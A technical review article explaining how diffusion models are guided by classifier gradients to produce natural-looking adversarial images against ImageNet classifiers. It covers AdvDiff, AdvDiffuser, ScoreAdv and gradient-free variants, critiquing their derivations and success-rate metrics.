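# Guided diffusion sampling for natural-looking adversarial examples against image classifiers

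## Diffusion sampling, guidance and adversarial examples

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. In much of this research, the list comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial example is a picture that a classifier gets wrong and a person gets right. Researchers first made such pictures by altering a photograph's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Guided diffusion sampling is a newer method that aims to make pictures that look like ordinary photographs and still fool the classifier. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion, to draw a new picture out of random noise or redraw an existing photograph. As the model works, a classifier's gradients push the picture towards a wrong answer. A gradient is the direction of change in the pixels that raises the classifier's score for some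 class fastest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, counted eighteen papers that attack image classifiers with diffusion models, the earliest from 2023.

If a researcher asks the generator for a lemon and steers it towards tennis ball, lemon is the intended class and tennis ball is the target class. When a method starts from a photograph, the intended class is the photograph's label. The true class is what a competent viewer says the finished picture shows. The procedure doesn't guarantee that this is still lemon, and if it isn't, the classifier's output may be correct.

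### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most later work builds, DDPM for short. They add Gaussian noise to a training image in 1,000 small steps. Step $t$ adds noise of variance $\beta_t$, which rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Write $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$. The noisy image at any step then follows directly from the clean image $x_0$:

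$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

By the last step the weight on $x_0$ is below one hundredth, and for practical purposes $x_T$ is pure noise.

Training is simple. The program picks an image, a step and some noise at random, mixes them by this formula, and shows the mixture to a neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, whose task is to output the noise. The squared error between the real and the predicted noise is the whole training signal. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise and repeats one step from $t=T$ down to $t=1$:

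$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z.$$

The bracket subtracts a small portion of the predicted noise, and the factor in front restores the scale. The last term adds fresh noise $z$, scaled to standard deviation $\sigma_t$, except at the final step. Everything before that term is the mean of the step, $\mu_\theta(x_t,t)$, which guidance later shifts.

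The predicted noise, divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, also estimates the score, which is the gradient of $\log p(x_t)$. The score points in the direction in which the noisy image's probability increases fastest.

It also gives a forecast of the finished picture at any moment. Solving the noising formula for $x_0$, with the predicted noise in place of the real noise, yields

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

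This is Tweedie's formula in the notation of diffusion models. Ideally, $\hat x_0$ is the average of all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$, each weighted by its probability given $x_t$. An average of many different images is blurry, so early in sampling $\hat x_0$ shows little beyond colours and a rough layout, and it sharpens as the noise is removed. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling as a progression from coarse structure to fine detail. Guidance at an early step can therefore change what the image depicts, while guidance at a late step mostly affects texture.

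A thousand passes through a large network make DDPM slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found that the same trained network supports a faster sampler, DDIM. In its usual form each step computes $\hat x_0$ and then returns it to the next lower noise level:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

(The DDIM paper writes $\alpha_t$ for what DDPM calls $\bar\alpha_t$.) The sampler adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise completely determines the picture. It can also skip most of the steps, and Song and colleagues obtained good pictures 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM. Because DDIM is deterministic, attackers can also run it in reverse to turn a photograph into the noise from which the model would regenerate it, at least approximately. This is called DDIM inversion, and it lets them alter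 a given photograph instead of generating a new one.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation further by running diffusion on a compressed version of the image. An encoder compresses the image into a much smaller array, the latent. Reducing each side by a factor of 8, for instance, turns a 512 × 512 image into a 64 × 64 grid. The diffusion model adds and removes noise in the latent, and a decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Text prompts guide the model through cross-attention layers, in which each part of the latent draws on the words of the prompt. Stable Diffusion works this way. An ordinary classifier takes pixels as input, so its gradient must pass back through the decoder to reach the latent.

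### Guidance

An unconditional diffusion model draws whatever class the noise happens to lead to. Guidance makes it draw a chosen class $y$. The justification is Bayes' rule: up to a constant, $\log p(x_t\mid y)$ is the sum of $\log p(x_t)$ and $\log p(y\mid x_t)$. The diffusion model supplies the gradient of the first term and a classifier that of the second. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, put this into practice as classifier guidance. They shift the mean of every DDPM step,

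$$\tilde\mu=\mu_\theta(x_t,t)+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t),$$

where $p_\phi$ is the classifier and $\Sigma$ the variance of the step, so that the pull weakens as the noise runs out. For DDIM they subtract $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the same gradient from the predicted noise.

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. Multiplying the gradient by $s$ amounts to raising $p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$ to the power $s$, which concentrates the samples where the classifier is most confident. At $s=1$ the formula is Bayes' rule, but Dhariwal and Nichol found that this scale was too small for an unconditional ImageNet model. The classifier gave the requested class a probability of about 50%, but the pictures did not show that class when they inspected them. At scale 10 the probabilities came close to 100% and the pictures did show the requested class, which in their example was Pembroke Welsh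 corgi. The scale-1 samples show that a classifier can give substantial probability to a class that is absent from the picture even when nobody is attempting an attack.

A higher guidance scale makes the generated images less varied. For a model that already took the class label as an input, recall (the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones) fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.52 at scale 1 and 0.32 at scale 10. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.69 to 0.82 and then 0.88.

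Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images at every noise level. An attacker usually has to use an off-the-shelf classifier trained only on clean photographs. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) therefore give the classifier the Tweedie estimate $\hat x_0$ instead of $x_t$, which partly solves the problem. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that gradients from classifiers without noise training are often weak or misaligned at high noise, and that computing them at each step makes sampling much slower. Collins and colleagues also find that if the classifier lacks robustness to small perturbations, guidance tends to produce coherent pictures that the classifier assigns to the requested class $y$ but that do not show it, which is a defect in ordinary image generation but is what an attacker wants.

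Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had raised a related worry. Stepping along a classifier's gradient looks a good deal like an adversarial attack on it, so perhaps guided samples did well on classifier-based quality scores for that reason alone. Their alternative uses no classifier. During training the label $c$ is sometimes blank, so that one network learns to predict noise both with the label and without it. Sampling then combines the two predictions:

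$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

The difference between the predictions is the label's contribution, which $w$ amplifies. At $w=0$, the model uses the label-conditioned prediction without amplification. Some papers, including *NatADiff*, write $\omega=1+w$, so $\omega=1$ means no amplification. According to *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook account, classifier-free guidance produces much better images than classifier guidance in practice.

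Many attacks combine classifier-free guidance, which keeps the image looking like the intended class, with a classifier's gradient, which moves it towards the target class. AdvDiff, for example, adds the gradient after each denoising step. Each kind of guidance has its own scale, and the balance between them strongly affects what the final image shows.

### Three kinds of adversarial example

Let $f(x)$ be the class the classifier assigns to an image $x$, and let $O(x)$ be the class a competent human viewer would assign. $O$ is known as the oracle. Every adversarial example satisfies $f(x)\neq O(x)$.

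The oldest kind stays close to a real image. It adds to a natural image $x$ a perturbation $\delta$ whose size has a fixed limit $\eta$:

$$f(x+\delta)\neq O(x+\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\eta.$$

A common limit allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image in small gradient steps that increase the classifier's error, and brings the image back within the limit after each step. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks and counts the classifier as fooled if any of them succeeds.

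The limit hides the change, and it also means the researcher doesn't need to consult $O$, because an invisible change to a photograph of a lemon leaves it a photograph of a lemon. Without the limit, somebody has to look at the picture to check what it shows.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped the limit on how far an adversarial example can be from an original image. An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put up a new sign with a different typeface or size, and doesn't need to stay near any existing photograph. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any image, at any distance from an original, for which the classifier $f$ and the oracle $O$ disagree, $f(x)\neq O(x)$. The oracle accepts only images that look legitimate to people, so static that the classifier confidently mislabels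 does not qualify.

To find such images, Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator. In a GAN, an image-making network is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Once trained, the generator turns a vector $z$ of random numbers and a label into a picture in one pass. They searched over $z$ for pictures that the attacked classifier would get wrong, using a loss with three parts. The first rewards pictures to which the attacked classifier assigns the target class with high confidence. The second keeps $z$ near a random starting point, since otherwise the search might find the same picture repeatedly. The third rewards pictures that a separate classifier, which was part of the GAN's training, still assigns to the intended class.

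Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then labelled each picture or rejected it as not a legitimate image, and the majority answer was used. One experiment tested the attack on two classifiers of handwritten digits with certified defences, which are mathematical guarantees against small perturbations. The guarantees capped the success rate of such perturbations at 35.0% for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. By design, the classifiers got all of the generated digits wrong. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures made against the first classifier and 88.8% of those made against the second. Song and colleagues point out that the guarantees still hold, because they never covered pictures of this sort.

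Agreement was below average when the intended digit was 1. People agreed in only 48.3% and 57.3% of those pictures, so roughly half of the supposed failures on that digit were not failures on a 1. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces because they are easier to label than small photographs of everyday objects, which would have been more ambiguous for the workers. ImageNet is harder still because it includes many similar breeds and species.

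Natural adversarial examples are unmodified real photographs with $f(x)\neq O(x)$, so they are ordinary test errors that require no attacker. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected a set of them called ImageNet-A. The usual explanation is that classifiers learn shortcuts. Collins and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has come to rely on the sea as a cue for "shark" and may fail on a shark lying on sand. Many classifiers probably learn the same shortcuts from similar data, which would explain why several of them often misclassify the same photograph.

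Collins and colleagues treat the three kinds as nested. A natural example is a bounded one with $\delta=0$, and a bounded example is an unrestricted one that meets an extra condition. This nesting depends on the definitions used. Song and colleagues also require the classifier to label the original image correctly, so under their definition a plain test error does not automatically count as a perturbation-based example.

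### Intended class and true class

The oracle is expensive, and most papers on diffusion attacks leave it out of the count. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as a generated image for which $f(x)$ differs from $y$, the label they gave to the generator. They add in words that people should still see $y$, but the formula has no term for it. The attack success rate follows the same pattern. It is the share of generated images that the attacked classifier does not assign to the intended class or, in a targeted attack, the share that it assigns to the target class. For a lemon steered towards tennis ball, this count and the oracle definition disagree in two cases out of four:

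| A person sees | The classifier outputs | Attack success rate | Oracle definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | tennis ball | success | adversarial example |
| tennis ball | tennis ball | success | correct classification |
| tennis ball | lemon | failure | adversarial example |
| lemon | lemon | failure | correct classification |

The second row is the problem, because the attack counts as a success even though the picture has become a tennis ball and the classifier recognises it. Dai and colleagues call such pictures flipped-label examples and acknowledge that the attack success rate cannot reveal them. A picture with both a lemon and a tennis ball in it fits no row, because $O(x)$ returns a single class. The rate is also above zero without any steering, because a generator will sometimes draw the wrong thing and a classifier will sometimes misjudge a good picture.

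The gradients can come from a classifier other than the one under attack. The classifier that supplies them is called the surrogate classifier, and success against a classifier whose gradients were not used is called transfer. Song and colleagues found that their GAN-made digits reduced accuracy by 35.2% on a certified classifier that their method had never accessed. Researchers value transfer because a picture that fools several classifiers may expose a weakness they share, while one that fools a single classifier probably exploits a quirk of that classifier. Flipped pictures are not evidence of a shared weakness, because any classifier that can recognise a tennis ball will correctly label a picture that really shows one.

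Purification uses a diffusion model as a defence. The defender adds enough noise to the incoming picture to drown out a small perturbation, then runs the reverse steps to recover a clean picture for the classifier. This makes good sense against bounded perturbations, but a natural adversarial example has no perturbation to remove, so a picture of a shark lying on sand still shows a shark lying on sand after purification.

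### From GANs to diffusion models

Song and colleagues had shown that the idea works on digits and faces. It worked poorly on ImageNet, which Dai and colleagues attributed to the GAN. The GAN's generator was trained only on vectors $z$ from a normal distribution, and an attack that pushes $z$ along a gradient moves it out of that distribution. The vector also has few entries compared with the picture, so a small push can change the whole image. The resulting pictures are distorted or flipped.

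Dai and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but other evidence also supports the newer generators. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model reached an FID (a distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better) of 4.59, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN. Its recall was 0.52 against 0.28, so it covered much more of the variety in real photographs. Diffusion sampling was much slower, though. DDPM took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 tiny images on a graphics card, while a GAN took less than a minute to generate the same number on the same card. DDIM closed only part of that gap.

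The other argument is theoretical. Guidance can be derived from Bayes' rule, while nothing comparable supports a push on a GAN's vector. But Collins and colleagues point out that once a scale multiplies the classifier term, the sampler no longer follows the reverse of any noising process applied to images of class $y$, so it is no longer guaranteed to converge to such images. Diffusion still has a practical advantage. A GAN attack can only change one short vector, whereas a diffusion sampler can make many small pushes and repair the picture after each. Dai and colleagues expected that this process would almost never change the class people see in the picture, a prediction that the attack success rate cannot test.

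## Steering every sampling step: AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff

AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser introduced small adversarial changes to the image between denoising steps. Dai and colleagues posted AdvDiff in July 2023 and published it at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024. Chen, Gao and colleagues presented AdvDiffuser in October 2023. After an ordinary denoising step, both methods compute a gradient from the attacked classifier and move the image slightly along it before the next step. The surrogate and attacked classifiers are therefore the same network, unless the researcher also tests transfer.

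### AdvDiffuser

At each step, AdvDiffuser perturbs the diffusion model's predicted image to make the classifier more likely to get it wrong, then continues sampling from the result. Dai and colleagues describe the perturbation as a PGD step. PGD usually keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so it moves every pixel by the same amount, however steep the gradient is. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) points out that each perturbation also requires an extra gradient computation. It avoids this by training a new diffusion model on images that already contain adversarial perturbations. Ordinary sampling then produces adversarial images roughly in proportion to their share of the training data.

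AdvDiffuser can generate an image from scratch or work from a reference image. It tries to preserve the subject by using a class activation map as a mask. This is a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a classifier's score for a class. AdvDiffuser retains those regions and puts the perturbation into the less important areas. In a photograph of a lemon on a table, this should change the table and leave most of the lemon alone.

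AdvDiffuser's mask is sensible, and it is the part of the method that most directly affects whether the image keeps its true class. But the map shows what a classifier relies on, which may differ from what people rely on. If a classifier recognises sharks partly by the sea around them, the map may cover a lot of water and leave part of the shark unprotected.

Chen, Gao and colleagues tested AdvDiffuser on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CelebA (faces) and ImageNet. Its success rate was nearly 100% against the most robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers mainly by their accuracy under small, bounded perturbations. AdvDiffuser has no such bound, so its success doesn't contradict the ranking, much as the digits generated by Song and colleagues didn't contradict the certified guarantees.

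They also compared AdvDiffuser with GA-attack, which won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet, according to Dai, Liang and Xiao in *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*. AdvDiffuser's changes were six times smaller on LPIPS, a distance between two images computed from a neural network's features. Its FID was two to three times lower, and its SSIM, a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical images, was 0.28 higher. LPIPS and SSIM compare the finished picture with its original, so good scores make a change of class less likely, though they don't rule it out. Neither metric applies when the method starts from scratch, because there is no original.

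### AdvDiff's algorithm

AdvDiff starts from random noise, an intended class $y$ and a target class $y_a$. At every step $t$ it does four things:

1. It computes the noise prediction $\tilde\epsilon_t$ with classifier-free guidance towards the intended class.
2. It takes the ordinary DDPM step with that prediction and obtains $x_{t-1}$.
3. It feeds $x_{t-1}$ to the attacked classifier and computes $g_t$, the gradient of $\log p_f(y_a\mid x)$ at $x=x_{t-1}$, where $p_f$ is the classifier's probability.
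4. It adds a multiple of that gradient to the picture:

$$x^*_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,g_t.$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the step's variance and $s$ is the adversarial guidance scale. The next step starts from $x^*_{t-1}$. In the lemon example, the guidance in the noise prediction pulls the image towards lemon, and the added gradient pulls it towards tennis ball.

Once the sampler has finished, the program classifies the clean picture $x_0$ and saves it if the classifier outputs $y_a$. It then computes one more gradient, at $x_0$, and uses it to correct the starting noise:

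$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+\bar\sigma_T^2\,a\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0).$$

The variance $\bar\sigma_T^2=1-\bar\alpha_T$ is close to 1, so the scale $a$ roughly sets the size of the correction. Sampling then restarts from the corrected noise, and the outer loop runs $N$ passes. Dai and colleagues used $N=5$, $s=0.7$ and $a=0.5$ on ImageNet.

The only test for saving a picture is $f(x_0)=y_a$, so a flipped picture can be saved too. The algorithm as printed returns a picture if any pass succeeds. If the reported rates follow this algorithm, each ImageNet picture had up to five attempts.

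### Deriving the step from Bayes' rule

The aim is to draw the next image $x^*$ given three things: the current noisy image $x_t$, the intended class $y$, and the condition that the classifier outputs $y_a$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x^*\mid x_t,y,y_a)=\frac{p(x^*\mid x_t,y)\;p(y_a\mid x^*,x_t,y)}{p(y_a\mid x_t,y)}.$$

The denominator doesn't contain $x^*$, so it is a constant. The first factor on top is the ordinary denoising step, a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. For the second factor AdvDiff substitutes the attacked classifier's own probability, $p_f(y_a\mid x^*)$. Taking logarithms,

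$$\log p(x^*\mid x_t,y,y_a)=-\frac{\|x^*-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\log p_f(y_a\mid x^*)+\text{const}.$$

The classifier term has no convenient form, so Dai and colleagues replace it by its tangent at $\mu$. With $g=\nabla_\mu\log p_f(y_a\mid\mu)$, the term becomes $(x^*-\mu)^\top g$ plus a constant. Completing the square then gives

$$\log p(x^*\mid x_t,y,y_a)\approx-\frac{\|x^*-\mu-\sigma_t^2 g\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}.$$

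This is a Gaussian with the same variance as before and its mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$, so a sample from it is the ordinary sample $x_{t-1}$ plus $\sigma_t^2 g$. Dai and colleagues multiply the shift by $s$ and compute the gradient at $x_{t-1}$ rather than at $\mu$, reasoning that the two points are close. The result is Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance with the wrong label in place of the right one.

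The derivation is appealing because it targets the distribution $p(x\mid y,\,f(x)=y_a)$, which contains only pictures of lemons that the classifier labels as tennis balls. If every step were exact, and if the generator produced only lemons when conditioned on that class, AdvDiff could not produce a picture of an actual tennis ball. Whether it produces one in practice depends on how rough the approximations are.

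A picture made of a single number shows the size of one push. Let the classifier's probability for the target class be $p_f=\text{sigmoid}(5(x-1))$, which puts the decision boundary at $x=1$. The ordinary step has landed on $x=0$, where the probability is 0.67%. The derivative of $\log p_f$ is $5(1-p_f)$, or 4.97 at this point. With $\sigma^2=0.04$ and $s=0.7$, the shift is

$$0.04\times0.7\times4.97\approx0.14,$$

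and the probability roughly doubles, to 1.3%.

The random part of the same step has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a single push is smaller than the typical noise. But the noise tends to cancel over many steps, while the pushes all go in the same direction. Nine pushes would carry $x$ over the boundary if the denoiser did nothing to undo them. The pushes shrink once $x$ is past the boundary. At $x=2$, the classifier gives the target class a probability of 99.3% and the push is only 0.001, whereas a signed PGD step would still move the picture by its full 0.14.

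### Where the derivation is weak

The formula applies an ordinary classifier at every step, but for most of the run $x_{t-1}$ is too noisy for such a classifier to classify accurately. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this, having found the guidance ineffective early in sampling. They suggested training a separate classifier but left that to future work. DDPM's variance also shrinks about 200-fold between the noisy end and the clean end, so the same gradient gives the weakest push when the image is clear enough to classify.

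With a guidance scale other than 1, the guidance also no longer follows from Bayes' rule. At $s=0.7$ the classifier's probability enters as $p_f(y_a\mid x)^{0.7}$, a weaker condition than the one in the derivation. The scale is set by what works well in practice, and Dai and colleagues say that AdvDiff is sensitive to it and that each new diffusion model needs its own value. At $s=10$ their images had noisy textures.

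Substituting $p_f(y_a\mid x^*)$ for $p(y_a\mid x^*,x_t,y)$ also assumes that the two labels are independent given the image. This holds for a finished image, because the classifier's output depends only on the image, but it fails partway through sampling. Suppose the generator's label $y$ is "lemon" and the target label $y_a$ is "tennis ball". A yellowish blur could still become either one, and the generator's label largely determines which, so it also affects the classifier's eventual output. The exact term would be the average of $p_f(y_a\mid x_0)$ over all the lemons the blur could still become. AdvDiff instead uses the classifier's output on the blur itself, which rewards any resemblance to a tennis ball, even when the blur is turning into an actual tennis ball.

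The ImageNet experiments depart from the derivation in another way. They used latent diffusion with 200 DDIM steps. DDIM in its usual form adds no noise, so $\sigma_t=0$ and the printed update would not move the picture. The supplement therefore uses Dhariwal and Nichol's DDIM correction instead. It takes the gradient of the target class's log-probability at the noisy image $x_t$, multiplies it by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ and subtracts the result from the predicted noise.

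Putting the corrected noise into the DDIM formula gives the ordinary next image plus $C_t$ times the gradient, where

$$C_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right).$$

Dai and colleagues then remark that the guidance scale can replace this factor, $C_t$. Because $C_t$ ties the size of the push to the noise level, replacing it with a fixed number gives an ordinary gradient step whose size is chosen by hand.

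The correction to the starting noise has the weakest justification. Its derivation expands $\log p_f(y_a\mid x_T)$ around $x_T=x_0$, which assumes the two are close. But $x_T$ is practically pure noise, and the classifier's gradient at a clean picture can't be used to predict its behaviour at $x_T$. The outer loop makes more sense as a search. In DDIM the starting noise determines the picture, so one can search for noise that produces a misclassified picture. The true gradient for that search would have to pass back through all 200 sampling steps, but AdvDiff skips them and applies the gradient at $x_0$ directly to $x_T$.

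Even so, the correction to $x_T$ seems to help. In AdvDiff's ablation, more passes raised the success rate against an accurate classifier but somewhat reduced image quality. The correction pushes $x_T$ out of the normal distribution, a fault that Dai and colleagues had also found with GAN attacks. The damage is usually mild, probably because a single gradient is a small part of such a large array, but at $a=10$ the images were noisy.

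### How AdvDiff compares

Dai and colleagues compared AdvDiff with several other attacks on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. One was DiffAttack, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*. It alters a photograph by changing its latent instead of its pixels. The table gives success rates against the plain classifier, the same classifier with purified inputs, and a version trained on PGD examples.

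| Attack | Plain ResNet-50 | With purification | Adversarially trained | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 22.2% | 56.2% | 0.5 |
| GAN attack (BigGAN) | 96.8% | 40.1% | 81.5% | 11.2 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 28.9% | 90.6% | 38.6 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 30.6% | 88.4% | 28.2 |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 41.6% | 92.4% | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 75.2% | 94.5% | 9.6 |

The AdvDiffuser row needs some caution. Dai and colleagues had the official code for DiffAttack but wrote their own implementation of AdvDiffuser, and a competitor's version of a method is often not the best one. Another of their tables puts AdvDiffuser's figure under purification at 30.5%. A better implementation might well close the 4.4-point lead over AdvDiffuser on the plain classifier.

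The purification column is more informative. A success here is any output other than the intended class, so the classifier gave the intended class for 58.4% of AdvDiff's pictures after purification. Most of those pictures probably did show the intended class, and the classifier's earlier errors on them depended on detail that a little noise could destroy. The other 41.6% could be genuine classifier errors that survive purification, pictures that have turned into the target class, or pictures that ResNet-50 would have got wrong without any steering. Telling these apart would require labelling the pictures by hand and putting unsteered pictures through the same purification.

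The untargeted version uses the gradient $-\nabla\log p_f(y\mid x_{t-1})$, which pushes the image away from the intended class $y$ but not towards any particular other class. It survives purification far better, but the images are worse, with an FID of 22.8 against 16.2. This may be because the gradient keeps changing the image after the attack has succeeded, which may remove features that people use to recognise the object. Conditioning on the classifier not outputting $y$ would instead use the gradient of $\log(1-p_f)$, where $p_f$ is the probability of $y$. That gradient equals $-\frac{p_f}{1-p_f}\nabla\log p_f$ and goes to zero once the classifier no longer recognises the class. The version that Dai and colleagues used lacks the factor $\frac{p_f}{1-p_f}$, so it doesn't fade in this way.

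The targeted version transferred poorly. Its pictures were made against ResNet-50 and fooled that classifier 99.8% of the time, but they fooled the deeper ResNet-152 only 20.5% of the time, Inception-v3 14.9% and the transformer ViT-B 17.8%. This drop means that the targeted steering had mostly found weaknesses peculiar to ResNet-50. AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack did about as well or better on most of these classifiers, and DiffAttack reached 43.9% on Inception-v3. The exception was BEiT, another transformer, which failed on 78% to 82% of the pictures from every diffusion attack. These high and similar rates suggest that BEiT has trouble with these generated pictures in general.

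Adversarial training on AdvDiff pictures helps only somewhat. Dai and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where a ResNet-18 without adversarial training had 7.9% accuracy under AdvDiff. Training on PGD examples raised this to 13.5%, and training on 1,000 AdvDiff pictures per digit raised it to 32.6%. They attribute the limited gain to the attacker's ability to keep drawing new starting noise and generate pictures unlike any in the training set.

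### ScoreAdv and the return of the mask

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, keep AdvDiff's update unchanged and combine it with a mask like AdvDiffuser's. Their map comes from ScoreCAM, which needs no gradients. It takes each of the classifier's internal activation maps, enlarges it to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it and records the class score for what remains visible. Maps that preserve a high score get a high weight in the final mask $m$. At each step the method adds the appropriate amount of noise to the reference photograph and blends it with the steered image:

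$$x_{t-1}=\tilde x_{t-1}\odot(1-m)+x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}\odot m.$$

The image stays close to the photograph where $m$ is near 1, and the steering can change it freely where $m$ is near 0. Replacing the map with one from the gradient-based GradCAM lowered success on ResNet-50 from 97.6% to 92.6% and raised FID from 44.9 to 56.8.

ScoreAdv also partly fixes the noisy-image problem. When the attacked model is a face recogniser, Huang and Tang compute the gradient at the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$, because such models are trained on clean photographs. ImageNet classifiers are too, but for these they still compute the gradient at the noisy image. Collins and colleagues' NatADiff uses $\hat x_0$ for classifiers, and also augments the classifier's input so that the gradient adds visible features of the target class.

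Huang and Tang reran the older methods on ResNet-50 and obtained 92.1% for AdvDiff, 91.4% for AdvDiffuser and 87.0% for DiffAttack. The order is the same as in AdvDiff's own comparison, but AdvDiff's lead over AdvDiffuser is smaller, at 0.7 points. In their transfer tests, AdvDiff's images fooled ViT-B in 40.4% of cases and Inception-v3 in 47.2%, two to three times the rates Dai and colleagues had reported. Those rates are close to Dai and colleagues' results for the untargeted version (36.0% and 42.7%), so the two papers may have run different variants. ScoreAdv averaged 51.2% on the nine classifiers whose gradients it hadn't used, against 49.7% for AdvDiff. The image-quality table includes AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack but omits AdvDiff, the closest competitor, so it is hard to say how much ScoreAdv improves on AdvDiff.

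### Dropping the claim about labels

Another line of work gives up the idea that the result is a sample from a true conditional distribution. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) treats the attacked classifier and the required closeness to an original image $x_{\text{ori}}$ as two separate distributions and multiplies them:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\propto p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y_a)\;p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid x_{\text{ori}}).$$

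The first factor is high where the classifier predicts the target class, and the second is high near the original image. When a diffusion model replaces the second factor, each sampling step again becomes a Gaussian with a shifted mean. The shift is $\frac{c}{T}\Sigma g$, where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step, $T$ the number of steps, $c$ a free weight and $g$ the classifier's gradient computed through the predicted clean image. This is nearly AdvDiff's update, with $c/T$ in place of $s$. Because the weight is now part of the definition, any value of it is consistent with Bayes' rule, and the derivation doesn't require the two labels to be independent. However, the formula no longer guarantees that the picture shows the intended class, which now depends on the picture staying close to the original.

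*DiffAdvMAP* (Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) also uses a posterior distribution, which combines the diffusion model's learned prior over real images with explicit constraints. An adversarial constraint makes the classifier fail. A reconstruction constraint adapts the method to different situations, whereas earlier attacks each suited only one set of conditions. On ImageNet, the paper reports a better trade-off between image quality, flexibility and transferability than earlier unrestricted attacks.

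### Steering without gradients

All these methods need the gradients of some classifier. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, replaced them with estimates from the attacked classifier's output probabilities. Let $S(x)$ be the log-probability of the leading wrong class. The program tries $q$ random directions $u_k$, moves the image a small distance $\eta$ along each, and records how much $S$ changes:

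$$\hat g=\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{q\,\eta}\,u_k.$$

In the one-number example, a trial move of $\eta=0.1$ gives an estimate of 4.96, while the true gradient is 4.97. A real latent contains thousands of numbers, so the estimate is much noisier and takes many queries.

The attack starts from a photograph, uses DDIM inversion to go back over the last 5 of 20 steps, and then denoises again. After each denoising step, it changes each entry of the latent by at most 0.1 in the direction of the estimate's sign. This is essentially a PGD step, the kind that Dai and colleagues had blamed for poor image quality. With 720 queries per image, the attack lowered the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%, while FID rose only from 57.8 for the clean photographs to 59.6. Signed steps therefore don't have to ruin image quality, at least when they are small and act on the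 latent.

The best transfer-based attack, APA-GC, reduced accuracy to 17.7% with an FID of 72.0. The comparison gives the new method an advantage because it can query the classifier it attacks. On four adversarially trained classifiers, the new method reduced accuracy to 9.6%, compared with 16.5% for APA-GC.

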